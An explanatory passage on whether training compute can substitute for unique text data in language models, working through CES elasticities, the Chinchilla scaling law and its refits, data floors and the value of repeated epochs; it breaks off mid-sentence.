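# Can compute substitute for training data? The elasticity between the two in models of AI progress and growth

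## What does it mean for compute to replace data?

Companies that build AI models combine computing power, or compute, with training data, which for a language model is mostly text. The elasticity of substitution between the two measures how readily more of one makes up for less of the other. Economists devised the measure to describe how firms trade machines against workers. It bears on forecasts of AI because compute is growing far faster than the supply of text, so that developers can expect to have more computing power than fresh text to spend it on. A forecaster who extrapolates progress from compute alone has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the shortage will not matter. Economists who model explosive growth face the same choice. (Explosive growth is growth whose rate keeps rising; in the strict mathematical sense, output would become infinite in finite time, though some authors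 use the phrase for anything above 30% a year.)

### Training and the rule C = 6ND

A language model is a very large formula for predicting text. Its developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about 0.8 of an English word. The formula contains N adjustable numbers, called parameters. At each point in the training text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows.

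The loss is the average prediction error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1 in 20 has a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0. Human writing is never fully predictable, so some loss remains however good the model is. The rest is the reducible loss, which more parameters or more data could remove.

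Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6 × N × D operations. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) also uses six operations per parameter per token for training, and two for running a finished model. The rule fits real models well. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 16 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The rule gives 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, close to Epoch AI's own figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵.

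D counts every token processed, including repeats. The number of different tokens available is the unique data, U, and one full pass over them is an epoch, so D equals U times the number of epochs. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its notation. Because compute, C, already includes D, it makes little sense to ask whether compute can replace processed tokens, and the useful comparison is between C and U. A developer with a fixed library of text can still use more compute on it by training a larger model, making more passes, or adopting methods that use more compute per token. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), repeated tokens still add to D but may bring diminishing returns compared with fresh ones. Compute replaces data to the extent that using more compute in these ways achieves a loss that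 would otherwise have required more unique text.

Statistical theory gives a reason to expect limits on how far compute can replace data. Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, splits prediction error into two parts. The first arises when a model is too simple to capture the patterns in the data, and more compute reduces it by allowing a more complex model. The second arises when a model fits accidents of its particular sample, and a more complex model increases it unless the sample also grows. Kasy concludes that more compute improves models only if data are abundant. The argument shows that compute and data reduce different parts of the error, but how much of one offsets a given shortfall in the other has to be measured.

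### Compute is outgrowing text

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) starts from two growth rates. Compute used for pre-training, the first and broadest phase of training, grows by a factor of about 4 a year, while web text grows by a factor of about 1.03. The compute figure now looks slightly low. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. For AI models in general, it estimates a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010.

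This pace may not last. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year since 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding their compute faster than the world's total has grown. But Epoch AI points out that once the top labs hold a much larger share of the world's compute, their growth will depend more closely on total chip production.

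The figure for text is less certain. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and some repetition, and expect developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. They base this on an estimate of 510 trillion tokens for the whole indexed web, with an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. For growth, they chose a range of 0 to 10% a year because the evidence was mixed. Google's index seemed hardly to have grown in a decade, while the text on an average page and the number of internet users were each growing by 2 to 4% a year. The 3% that Kim and colleagues use is within this range, but nobody has measured it directly.

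Also, not all new text is written by people. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable web pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, and that this share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. If the number of pages grew by 3% a year, the number without such text would shrink by roughly 7% a year. Older pages remain available for training in archives, so the stock of human text isn't shrinking, but it could easily grow more slowly than the headline rate.

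Comparing 4 with 1.03 overstates the immediate shortfall, because developers do not need four times the text to use four times the compute. Since C = 6ND, a developer who keeps tokens and parameters in a constant ratio raises each by the square root of the increase in compute. Villalobos and colleagues assume about 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal ratio, which gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute when data are not limited. At a constant ratio, compute growth of 4 times a year requires 2 times as much text each year, growth of 5 times requires 2.2 times, and even the slower 2.5 times requires about 1.6. All of these are far above 1.10, the top of the range for the web. Actual training sets have grown faster still, by 3.7 times a year in Epoch AI's records. One reason to exceed the compute-optimal ratio is that a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run.

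### Isoquants and the elasticity of substitution

A production function is a formula that gives the output obtainable from each combination of inputs. Suppose a pizzeria, Hao and Merrill's example of a firm, has to make dough for 200 pizzas a night. It can use many hours of hand kneading and little machine time, or fewer hours of kneading and more machine time. The curve through all the combinations that yield exactly 200 pizzas' worth of dough is called an isoquant. Its slope at any point is the marginal rate of substitution, which is the number of extra machine-hours needed to replace one hour of kneading. The curve bends because the last hours of kneading, in which a cook fixes dough the machine has spoiled, are harder to replace than the first.

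For a language model, the inputs are compute C and unique data U, and the output is predictive performance. Kasy calls this production function well defined because a model's training objective is explicit and its score on that objective can stand for output. An isoquant is the set of all pairs of compute and unique data that give the same loss. The marginal rate of substitution is the number of extra operations needed to make up for one missing token.

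The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how fast that rate climbs as data become scarcer relative to compute:

σ = (percentage change in C/U) ÷ (percentage change in the marginal rate of substitution), with output held constant.

In calculus notation, σ = d ln(C/U) / d ln(MRS), where MRS = (∂Y/∂U) / (∂Y/∂C) and Y is output. When the ratio of compute to data rises by 1%, replacing a missing token takes 0.5% more compute if σ = 2 and 2% more if σ = 0.5. Economists call the inputs gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

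The elasticity σ depends only on the shape of the isoquants, which relabelling the output doesn't change. So σ is the same whether output means low loss, the inverse of reducible loss (Hao and Merrill's choice), or a benchmark score that depends on loss alone.

### From fixed proportions to perfect substitutes

In general σ varies from point to point. Modellers often assume that it does not, which leads to the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

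Y = [a·C^ρ + (1 − a)·U^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of compute. Better methods enter as multipliers on C and U, so compute-augmenting progress acts like having more C, and data-augmenting progress acts like having more U.

This family includes the familiar special cases. At σ = 0, the Leontief case, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like flour and yeast in a recipe. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = C^a × U^(1 − a). As σ goes to infinity the inputs become perfect substitutes, like two brands of the same flour. The table below measures both inputs in units of their present amounts, so that C = 1 and U = 1 give Y = 1, and sets a = ½. Its last four columns give the compute needed to hold output at 1 as unique data fall.

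| σ | Formula | Shape of the isoquant | U = 0.75 | U = 0.5 | U = 0.1 | U = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | min(C, U) | An L with a square corner | impossible | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 0.5 | 2 / (1/C + 1/U) | A curve that levels off well before either axis | 1.5 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | √(C × U) | A curve that nears both axes and never touches them | 1.33 | 2 | 10 | impossible |
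| 2 | ((√C + √U) / 2)² | A curve that meets both axes | 1.29 | 1.67 | 2.84 | 4 |
| ∞ (perfect substitutes) | (C + U) / 2 | A straight line | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |

The "impossible" entries in the second row follow from the formula. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so C^ρ shrinks towards zero as compute grows, and output approaches a fixed multiple of U, here 2U. Unlimited compute can therefore at most double output, and with half the present amount of data or less, no finite amount of compute restores the present output. Cobb–Douglas is the borderline case, in which output is zero without data, but any positive amount of data can produce the present output given enough compute.

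### Easy to replace, or possible to do without

In the column for U = 0.75, every row except fixed proportions needs between 1.25 and 1.5 times the present compute, so a slightly noisy experiment could hardly tell σ = 0.5 from perfect substitutes. But at U = 0.5, perfect substitutes need 1.5 times the present compute, while with σ = 0.5 no amount of compute is enough.

Discussions of data shortages often confuse the elasticity of substitution at a point with whether data is essential. The elasticity describes how quickly the compute needed to replace each further unit of data rises near the present mix of inputs. An input is essential if a given output cannot be reached without enough of it, however much there is of the others. People probably confuse the two because in a CES function the single number σ determines both. In other functions, the elasticity at one point does not determine whether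 an input is essential.

Suppose that output equals C + U or 4U, whichever is smaller. Starting from U = 1 and no compute, one unit of compute can replace one unit of data, with output unchanged, until three quarters of the data are gone. After that, adding compute has no effect. σ is infinite over the range where compute replaces data, but data are still essential because output is zero without them.

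Compute can also fully replace data even where the measured elasticity is low. Suppose we add a weak second technique that needs no data to the σ = 0.5 row of the table, so that Y = 2 / (1/C + 1/U) + C/100. Starting from C = U = 1, about a hundred times as much compute would produce the same output with no data. But the elasticity near that point is still about 0.5, so a forecaster who measured it there and assumed a CES function would wrongly conclude that data is essential.

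*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) defines the limit of substitution in training as the lowest loss attainable on a fixed body of text when developers spend unlimited compute on repeating, paraphrasing or otherwise extending it. Reaching a loss below that floor requires more data, though the same text may be ample for a less ambitious target.

The distinction matters in practice because compute is growing by a factor of 4 a year and text by a factor of 1.03, so the ratio of compute to text rises almost 900-fold in five years. An elasticity measured near today's ratio may serve for the first year or two of a forecast, but after that the forecast depends increasingly on parts of the isoquant that nobody has observed.

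### Three other elasticities

A value of σ is meaningful only for a specified pair of inputs. Few established values exist for compute and unique data, and many of the values people cite are for other pairs. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, argue that production functions should include data as a separate input, alongside capital, labour and technology. They observe that firms already substitute some compute for data by generating synthetic text, but that the elasticities "remain empirically undetermined".

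The elasticity between compute and unique data is most likely to be confused with the elasticity between model size (N) and data (D). Hao and Merrill derive a value of about 0.76 for the second from the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula DeepMind researchers published in 2022 to predict loss from N and D. The two elasticities differ because model size is only one component of compute and the formula treats repeated tokens as new.

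Debates about AI systems that speed up AI research focus on a different elasticity of substitution, the one between researchers and the compute they use for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate it with a CES function that does not include training data. They get either 2.58 or roughly zero, depending on how they count experiments.

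Finally, growth economists often treat the output of a whole economy as a CES combination of many tasks, from farming to surgery. Their σ describes how far abundant output from automated tasks makes up for scarcity in the tasks that still need people. It can be low even if compute easily replaces data in training, because the two elasticities describe different production processes. A model of AI and growth may contain both, sometimes under the same Greek letter.

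## Does the Chinchilla scaling law require fixed proportions?

The Chinchilla scaling law does not require fixed proportions, although the DeepMind researchers who published it in 2022 concluded that developers should double a model's training tokens whenever they double its parameters. In the law's formula, parameters and tokens can replace each other, so extra compute can help even without extra text. The formula also gives the compute needed to make up for a shortage of text, and the minimum amount of text below which no amount of compute is enough.

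### The formula and its constants

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor of human text would have. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training on a finite number of tokens. The sum of these two terms is the reducible loss. With β = 0.35, each doubling of the data cuts the remaining data term by about 22%.

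To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same amount of compute as DeepMind had used for its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. The formula is now known as the Chinchilla scaling law.

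Their constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. These turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the runs from a published chart, where the colour of each dot encodes its loss. They set aside five runs that fitted badly and refitted the formula to the rest:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 also made the published fit worse. Both new exponents have standard errors of about 0.02. The new estimate of B, 2085, is much less certain, with a standard error of 1293, because a small change in β can offset a large change in B.

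Fits to other models give different exponents. Hao and Merrill list three model families from the 2026 Olmo Hybrid project, with α between 0.18 and 0.25 and β between 0.21 and 0.23. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta (2026) fitted the same formula to a new grid of their own runs and got an α of 0.34 and a β of 0.31. For Farseer, a public collection of about 400 runs, they got 0.27 and 0.24. The exponents depend on the text and the training recipe, so no single set of constants holds for all language models.

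### Where 20 tokens per parameter comes from

Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute, C = 6ND. Using 1% more tokens and 1% fewer parameters leaves C unchanged. The extra tokens shrink the data term by β percent, and the missing parameters raise the size term by α percent. The loss is lowest when these two effects cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

If α = β, the size term and the data term are equal at the optimum, and the compute-optimal ratio is

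D/N = (B/A)^(1/α)

This ratio does not depend on C, so parameters and tokens should double together. If the exponents differ, the ratio changes in proportion to C^((α − β)/(α + β)). For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations, the corrected constants give 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 18 tokens per parameter. The original constants give about 59, which disagrees with the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues found by two other methods and used for Chinchilla.

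The ratio is less certain for larger models. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ operations. Videau and colleagues extrapolated from the Farseer runs to 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The Chinchilla formula gave about 380 tokens per parameter, while estimates that did not assume the formula gave 20 to 40.

The compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, whatever its value, is the one that reaches a given loss with the fewest operations. Many other combinations reach the same loss with more operations, so the ratio is not a technical requirement.

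Developers who have costs besides training to consider choose other combinations. Google trained Gemma-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, on 6 trillion tokens, or 857 tokens per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) includes it among several such cases. If the corrected constants applied to Gemma, a model with 26 billion parameters trained on half a trillion tokens would have reached the same loss with less than a third of the training compute, but it would cost 3.7 times as much to run.

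The ratio also assumes that text is free. Suppose each token has a price. Using 1% more parameters then adds 1% to the bill for compute, while using 1% more tokens adds 1% to the bill for compute and 1% to the bill for data. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on either must reduce the loss equally, so that

(β × data term) ÷ (α × size term) = 1 + (spending on data ÷ spending on compute)

If data is free, the right-hand side is 1, which gives the compute-optimal ratio again. Now suppose both exponents are 0.35 and the developer spends as much on data as on compute. The cheapest way to reach the same loss then uses 44% as many tokens and 1.4 times as much compute as when data is free. If the compute-optimal ratio was 20 tokens per parameter, the new ratio is below 3. If the scaling law required fixed proportions, prices could not change the mix of data and compute.

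### The elasticity between model size and data

Hao and Merrill derive their elasticity of 0.76 between N and D from the marginal rate of substitution, which here is the effect of one more parameter on the loss divided by the effect of one more token:

MRS = (α × A/N^(α+1)) ÷ (β × B/D^(β+1))

When α = β this simplifies to (A/B) × (D/N)^(1+α). A 1% rise in the ratio of tokens to parameters therefore raises the marginal rate of substitution by (1 + α)%, and

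σ = 1/(1 + α)

For α, Hao and Merrill use the average of the two original exponents, 0.312. When the exponents differ, σ varies along the curve but stays between 1/(1 + α) and 1/(1 + β). The average gives the exact σ at the compute-optimal mix. The corrected exponents give a σ of 0.74, and those of the Olmo Hybrid families give 0.81 to 0.83.

So model size and data are gross complements, but they are far from being needed in fixed proportions. When the two exponents are equal, the Chinchilla law is a CES function with ρ = −α, up to a monotonic transformation of output.

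The finding that σ is below 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because any positive exponents in the formula make σ less than 1. Fitting the formula to training runs can only determine how far below 1 σ is, and could never show that model size and data are gross substitutes. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, fitted a law of this type, with separate terms for data, training steps and model size, to 80 ways of adapting an image classifier. They point out that the law's form makes the inputs complements, and that computer scientists appear to assume this implicitly.

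Hao and Merrill find a σ of 0.76, but they build their economic model on fixed proportions. They set an AI model's quality equal to the smaller of a·N^α and b·D^β, where a and b stand for how efficiently a training method uses parameters (N) and data (D). They describe this as an idealisation that simplifies the analysis. A profit-maximising firm would never pay for parameters or tokens beyond the point where the two expressions are equal, so N determines D and the problem has one fewer variable.

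Fixed proportions are a reasonable approximation for a firm that can get all the text it wants. With equal exponents and free data, such a firm keeps tokens and parameters in a constant ratio under either formula. When text is limited, fixed proportions imply that a larger model trained on the same text is no better, whereas under the Chinchilla law it keeps improving as the size term shrinks toward zero. Starting from a compute-optimal model, this can remove up to half of the reducible loss. Hao and Merrill also apply fixed proportions to firms with limited data, where the approximation is weakest.

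### The elasticity between compute and data

Forecasters need the elasticity between compute and data, which Hao and Merrill do not calculate. The derivation below uses the same definition of σ and the same law. It assumes that developers use each token once, so that the tokens processed, D, equal the unique data, U. (Repeating text relaxes this.)

Since C = 6ND, the number of parameters is N = C/(6D). With α = β, the law becomes

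L − E = A × (6D/C)^α + B/D^α

Data now appear in both terms. At a given level of compute, more tokens shrink the data term but raise the size term, because the model must have fewer parameters. Let s be the data term divided by the size term. It equals 1 at the compute-optimal mix and rises as data become scarce.

Using 1% more compute on the same data lowers the loss by α percent of the size term. Using 1% more data with the same compute lowers it by α percent of the difference between the data term and the size term. To hold the loss constant, a developer who loses 1% of the data therefore needs (s − 1)% more compute. In units of operations per token, this is

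MRS = (s − 1) × C/D

To find σ, follow the equal-loss curve as data fall by another 1%:

- Compute rises by (s − 1)%, so the ratio C/D rises by s%.
- The ratio s is proportional to (C/D²)^α, so it rises by α(s + 1)%.
- That makes s − 1 rise by αs(s + 1)/(s − 1) percent.
- The marginal rate of substitution rises by the sum of the first and third changes, s + αs(s + 1)/(s − 1) percent.

Dividing the percentage change in C/D by the percentage change in the marginal rate of substitution gives

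σ = (s − 1) / ((s − 1) + α(s + 1))

When the exponents α and β differ, s is the ratio of β times the data term to α times the size term, and the denominator becomes (s − 1) + αs + β.

At the compute-optimal mix s = 1, so σ = 0. Fixed proportions also give σ = 0, but here the curve has no square corner. At the optimum, an extra token does not help a developer with fixed compute, because using it would require a smaller model. The marginal rate of substitution is therefore zero, and any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms, which makes σ zero. But small losses of data take little compute to replace. With exponents of 0.35, a developer with 10% less data needs only 0.4% more compute to match the original performance. As data become scarcer, σ rises towards 1/(1 + α), the elasticity between model size and data.

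### What a shortage of data costs

Take α = β = 0.35, and start from the compute-optimal mix, where each term is half of the reducible loss. Halving the data multiplies the data term by 2^0.35, or 1.27. To keep the loss unchanged, the size term must shrink to 0.73 of its old value, which takes a model 2.5 times as large. Training that model on half as many tokens takes 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 times the compute. In general, if d is the fraction of the optimal data that remains,

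compute needed = d × (2 − d^(−α))^(−1/α)

as a multiple of the compute at the optimum. The table below applies this formula, assuming 20 tokens per parameter at the start. Its fifth column gives the extra compute needed, at the margin, for each further 1% of data lost.

| Data, as a share of the optimum | Model size | Compute | Tokens per parameter | Extra compute per 1% less data | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
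| All | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Three quarters | 1.4 | 1.03 | 11 | 0.24% | 0.23 |
| Half | 2.5 | 1.25 | 4 | 0.76% | 0.44 |
| A third | 6.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.8% | 0.57 |
| A quarter | 16 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 3.3% | 0.64 |
| A fifth | 57 | 11 | 0.07 | 6.2% | 0.68 |
| A sixth | 360 | 60 | 0.009 | 14% | 0.71 |
| A seventh | 42,000 | about 6,000 | 0.00007 | 81% | 0.74 |
| Less than 13.8% | impossible | impossible | | | |

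At the floor of 13.8% of the original data, the data term alone equals the entire original reducible loss. With any less data, even an infinitely large model, whose size term is zero, could not match the original loss. The floor is 2^(−1/0.35) for exponents of 0.35. A seventh of the data, or 14.3%, is just above it, so going from a fifth of the data to a seventh would multiply the compute needed to reach the same loss by more than 500.

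Compute can replace some of the data but not all of it, so neither fixed proportions nor easy substitution describes this pattern. A forecaster who assumed fixed proportions would conclude that no amount of compute could make up for losing half the data, when a quarter more is enough. Seeing developers cope with that first shortage might lead a forecaster to assume easy substitution instead, and so to overlook the minimum amount of data that compute can't replace. That minimum is hard to see from the trend in σ alone. σ rises all the way down the table, which might suggest that data is getting easier to replace, but the important fact is that it stays below 1. The extra compute needed to replace each further 1% of the data climbs from almost nothing to 81%.

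Reaching a loss of L takes at least (B/(L − E))^(1/β) tokens, however large the model, so data are essential under this law. With the corrected constants, the formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla, which would take at least about 190 billion tokens to reach. Halving the reducible loss, L − E, raises this minimum about sevenfold.

Gopher is a real case of training with little data. By the corrected formula, a model with 47 billion parameters trained on 890 billion tokens would have matched Gopher's loss with half the compute. So Gopher used about a third of the optimal data and twice the optimal compute for that loss, as in the table's fourth row. DeepMind had made the model too large. It was not short of text, since it trained Chinchilla on far more soon afterwards.

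The same formula gives the benefit of more compute when the supply of text stops growing. Starting from the compute-optimal mix, using 10 times the compute on the same amount of data lowers the loss as much as using 6.4 times the compute would if data grew in balance with it. With data still fixed, 100 times the compute matches a balanced expansion to 19 times the compute, and 1,000 times matches one to 32 times. Unlimited compute matches a balanced expansion to at most 52 times.

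### How reliable is the floor?

The effect of losing half the data is nearly the same whichever exponents are right, but the floor depends on them. The next table repeats the calculation for several fits. In each row, the shortage is relative to that fit's optimal amount of data, and σ is the elasticity between model size and data at the compute-optimal mix.

| Fit | α | β | σ, size and data | Compute at half the data | Compute at a quarter | Floor |
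|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla runs, original fit | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.76 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 12% |
| Chinchilla runs, corrected fit | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.74 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 14% |
| Olmo Hybrid, three families | 0.18–0.25 | 0.21–0.23 | 0.81–0.83 | 1.1 | 1.7–2.0 | 3–5% |
| Farseer runs, Chinchilla formula | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 7% |
| Farseer runs, coupled formula | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 13% |
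| Meta's runs, Chinchilla formula | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 12% |
| Meta's runs, coupled formula | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 2.0 | impossible | 37% |

The coupled formula is Videau and colleagues' proposed replacement for the Chinchilla law:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

They introduced the outer exponent k because the Chinchilla formula makes its largest errors where model size and data are most out of balance. In that formula, the benefit of adding parameters does not depend on the amount of data, but in their runs, enlarging both together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate effects. When they predicted their largest runs from smaller ones, the average error was 5.2% with the Chinchilla formula and 0.7% with the formula that includes k.

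The exponent k does not affect substitution directly, because raising the bracket to a power changes the loss assigned to each equal-loss curve but not the curve's shape. However, including k changes the best-fitting values of α and β, which do affect substitution. On Meta's runs, including k raises the floor from 12% to 37%. The effect is smaller on the Farseer runs. On the original Chinchilla runs, k is closer to 1, and the formulas with and without it predict about equally well. Training settings may explain part of the difference between these results, because Videau and colleagues caution that badly chosen settings can hide or exaggerate the interaction between model size and data.

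An older law, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2020, supports the same conclusion as the coupled fit to Meta's runs. Like that fit, it has an outer exponent. Its published constants give inner exponents of about 0.8 for model size and 1 for data, so σ between model size and data is between 0.50 and 0.56.

There is also direct evidence that the formula is unreliable where data are scarcest. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4. These runs had losses up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute, and nobody has established why the formula fits them badly. In the first table, every row with a quarter of the data or less is also below 0.4 tokens per parameter. When Besiroglu and colleagues included the five runs, β rose to 0.45, which would put the floor at 16%. The multiples of 11 and 6,000 therefore come from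 applying the formula in a range where few models exist and it already fits poorly.

Many other published scaling laws say little about substitution, because their designers trained every model at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, or nearly so. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show why this is a problem. If D is always 20N and the exponents are equal, then

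L = E + (A + B/20^α)/N^α

The runs determine only the sum in brackets. A large A with a small B fits them as well as a small A with a large B, but data would hardly matter in the first case and would matter a great deal in the second. Kricheli and colleagues tested whether published designs can separate the two terms. Of the 24 designs they could check, 13 failed, three of them because they used a single ratio. The Chinchilla runs, with ratios from 0.036 to 341, pass the test.

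Even a well-designed set of runs can be fitted by a range of constants. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for alternative constants that fit four published sets of runs at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They extrapolated each fit to 300 times the largest compute in the set. The resulting estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the set. The comparison uses 20 tokens per parameter throughout, so this uncertainty arises even without a shortage of data.

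The fits agree much better near the optimum. In all of them, a developer can make up for losing half the optimal data with at most twice the compute. They all also have a floor, but the formulas guarantee one, and its position varies from 3% to 37% of the optimal data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained all their models on less than one epoch of text, so their formula sets a minimum on tokens processed. A developer can process more tokens than they own by repeating text.

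## How far can the same data be reused?

A second pass over the same text lowers a model's loss almost as much as new text would. Later passes help less, and eventually the loss stops falling or starts to rise. In the experiments below, this happened after between about 4 and more than 60 passes, depending on model size, the amount of text and the training settings. Repetition therefore reduces the amount of unique text needed to reach a given loss, but there is still a minimum.

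Each extra epoch, or pass through the data, takes as much compute as the first but needs no new text. Repetition helps because each token changes the parameters only slightly, so one pass leaves much of the text's information unlearned. The model learns less from each further pass. It also starts to overfit, or memorise incidental details of its training text, so repetition can make it worse.

### A law for repeated text

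The best-known estimate of how useful repeated text is for training comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 8.7 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens and for up to 1,500 epochs. The text came from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. In some experiments they fixed the unique text at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and varied the model size and the number of epochs. In others they fixed the model and the compute and varied the amount of unique text, so runs with less of it repeated it more often.

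Their law starts from the assumption that each repeat of a text is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. Adding up the values of all the repeats gives, to a close approximation,

effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

R is the number of repeats, one less than the number of epochs. Effective data, which replaces D in the Chinchilla formula, is the amount of new text that would improve the model as much in a single pass. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the law to 182 of their runs and got an R* of 15.4, so each repeat is about 6% less valuable than the last. The table shows what this implies.

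| Pass | Value of this pass, relative to new text | Effective data so far, as a multiple of U |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100% | 1 |
| 2nd | 97% | 2.0 |
| 5th | 80% | 4.5 |
| 17th | 37% | 10.9 |
| 41st | 8% | 15.2 |
| Unlimited passes | 0% | 16.4 |

However often a developer repeats the text, it never counts for more than 16.4 times its own length.

In the most commonly quoted result, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens. Further repetition gave worthwhile gains up to about 16 epochs. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the same results as showing that the gains end at about 40 epochs.

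Scores on 19 language tasks follow a similar course. For models with 2.8 billion parameters, the average score was 20.9 after one epoch on 55 billion different tokens. With the same compute and less unique text it was 20.6 after 4 epochs, 19.2 after 14 and 14.1 after 44. (Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model 100.)

The 44-epoch runs did worse than the law predicts because their loss rose partway through training. The formula allows the value of a repeat to fall to zero but not below it, so Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most of the runs in which extra epochs or parameters had done harm. They argued that a developer could avoid the harm by stopping earlier or using a smaller model. That is reasonable advice, but excluding those runs means the law describes only runs in which repetition did no damage.

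Forecasters quickly adopted the law. Villalobos and colleagues used it to estimate that repetition could multiply the stock of text by 3 to 15. They then lowered the top of the range to 5 because developers rarely train for as many epochs as the higher factors require. Under the law, a factor of 15 takes 38 epochs, while a factor of 5 takes between five and six.

### Trading compute for unique text

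Under the Chinchilla law, the floor for a single pass is 13.8% of the optimal data when both exponents are 0.35. Repeating the data changes this calculation, because a developer who is short of text can use compute for extra passes as well as for a larger model.

The 2023 law also discounts model size. Parameters beyond the number that would be compute-optimal for one pass over the unique text lose value, with a constant of only 5.3, so even an infinitely large model counts as having just 6.3 times that many parameters. This discount has a large effect, so the next table shows the trade between compute and data with and without it. Each entry is the compute needed to keep the loss unchanged, as a multiple of the compute at the optimum, with the best choice of model size and epochs.

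| Unique data, as a share of the optimum | One epoch only | Repeats lose value | Repeats and extra parameters lose value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.25 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| A quarter | 4.1 | 1.07 | 1.4 |
| An eighth | impossible | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| A twentieth | impossible | 1.8 | impossible |
| A fiftieth | impossible | 6.2 | impossible |
| Floor | 13.8% | 0.8% | 10.2% |

When only a quarter of the optimal text is available, repeating it cuts the compute needed from about four times the optimum to between 1.07 and 1.4 times. Modest shortages of text therefore take little extra compute to make up in either version. The versions differ on severe shortages. If only repeats lose value, the minimum share of the optimal text falls by a factor of 16.4, to 0.8%. If extra parameters lose value too, the minimum is 10.2%, hardly lower than without repetition.

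These two floors come from the same formula and differ only in one constant, the 5.3 for model size. Later work gives reasons to doubt both that constant and the assumption that repeating data never does harm.

### When extra passes raise the loss

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, for up to 16 epochs. They first fitted the Chinchilla formula to the single-epoch runs. Then they used it to predict the other runs as if every repeated token were new, and looked at how far the real losses exceeded the predictions. The excess grew faster than the number of repeats. It was also larger for larger models and for smaller bodies of text. Their simplest law adds a term for it:

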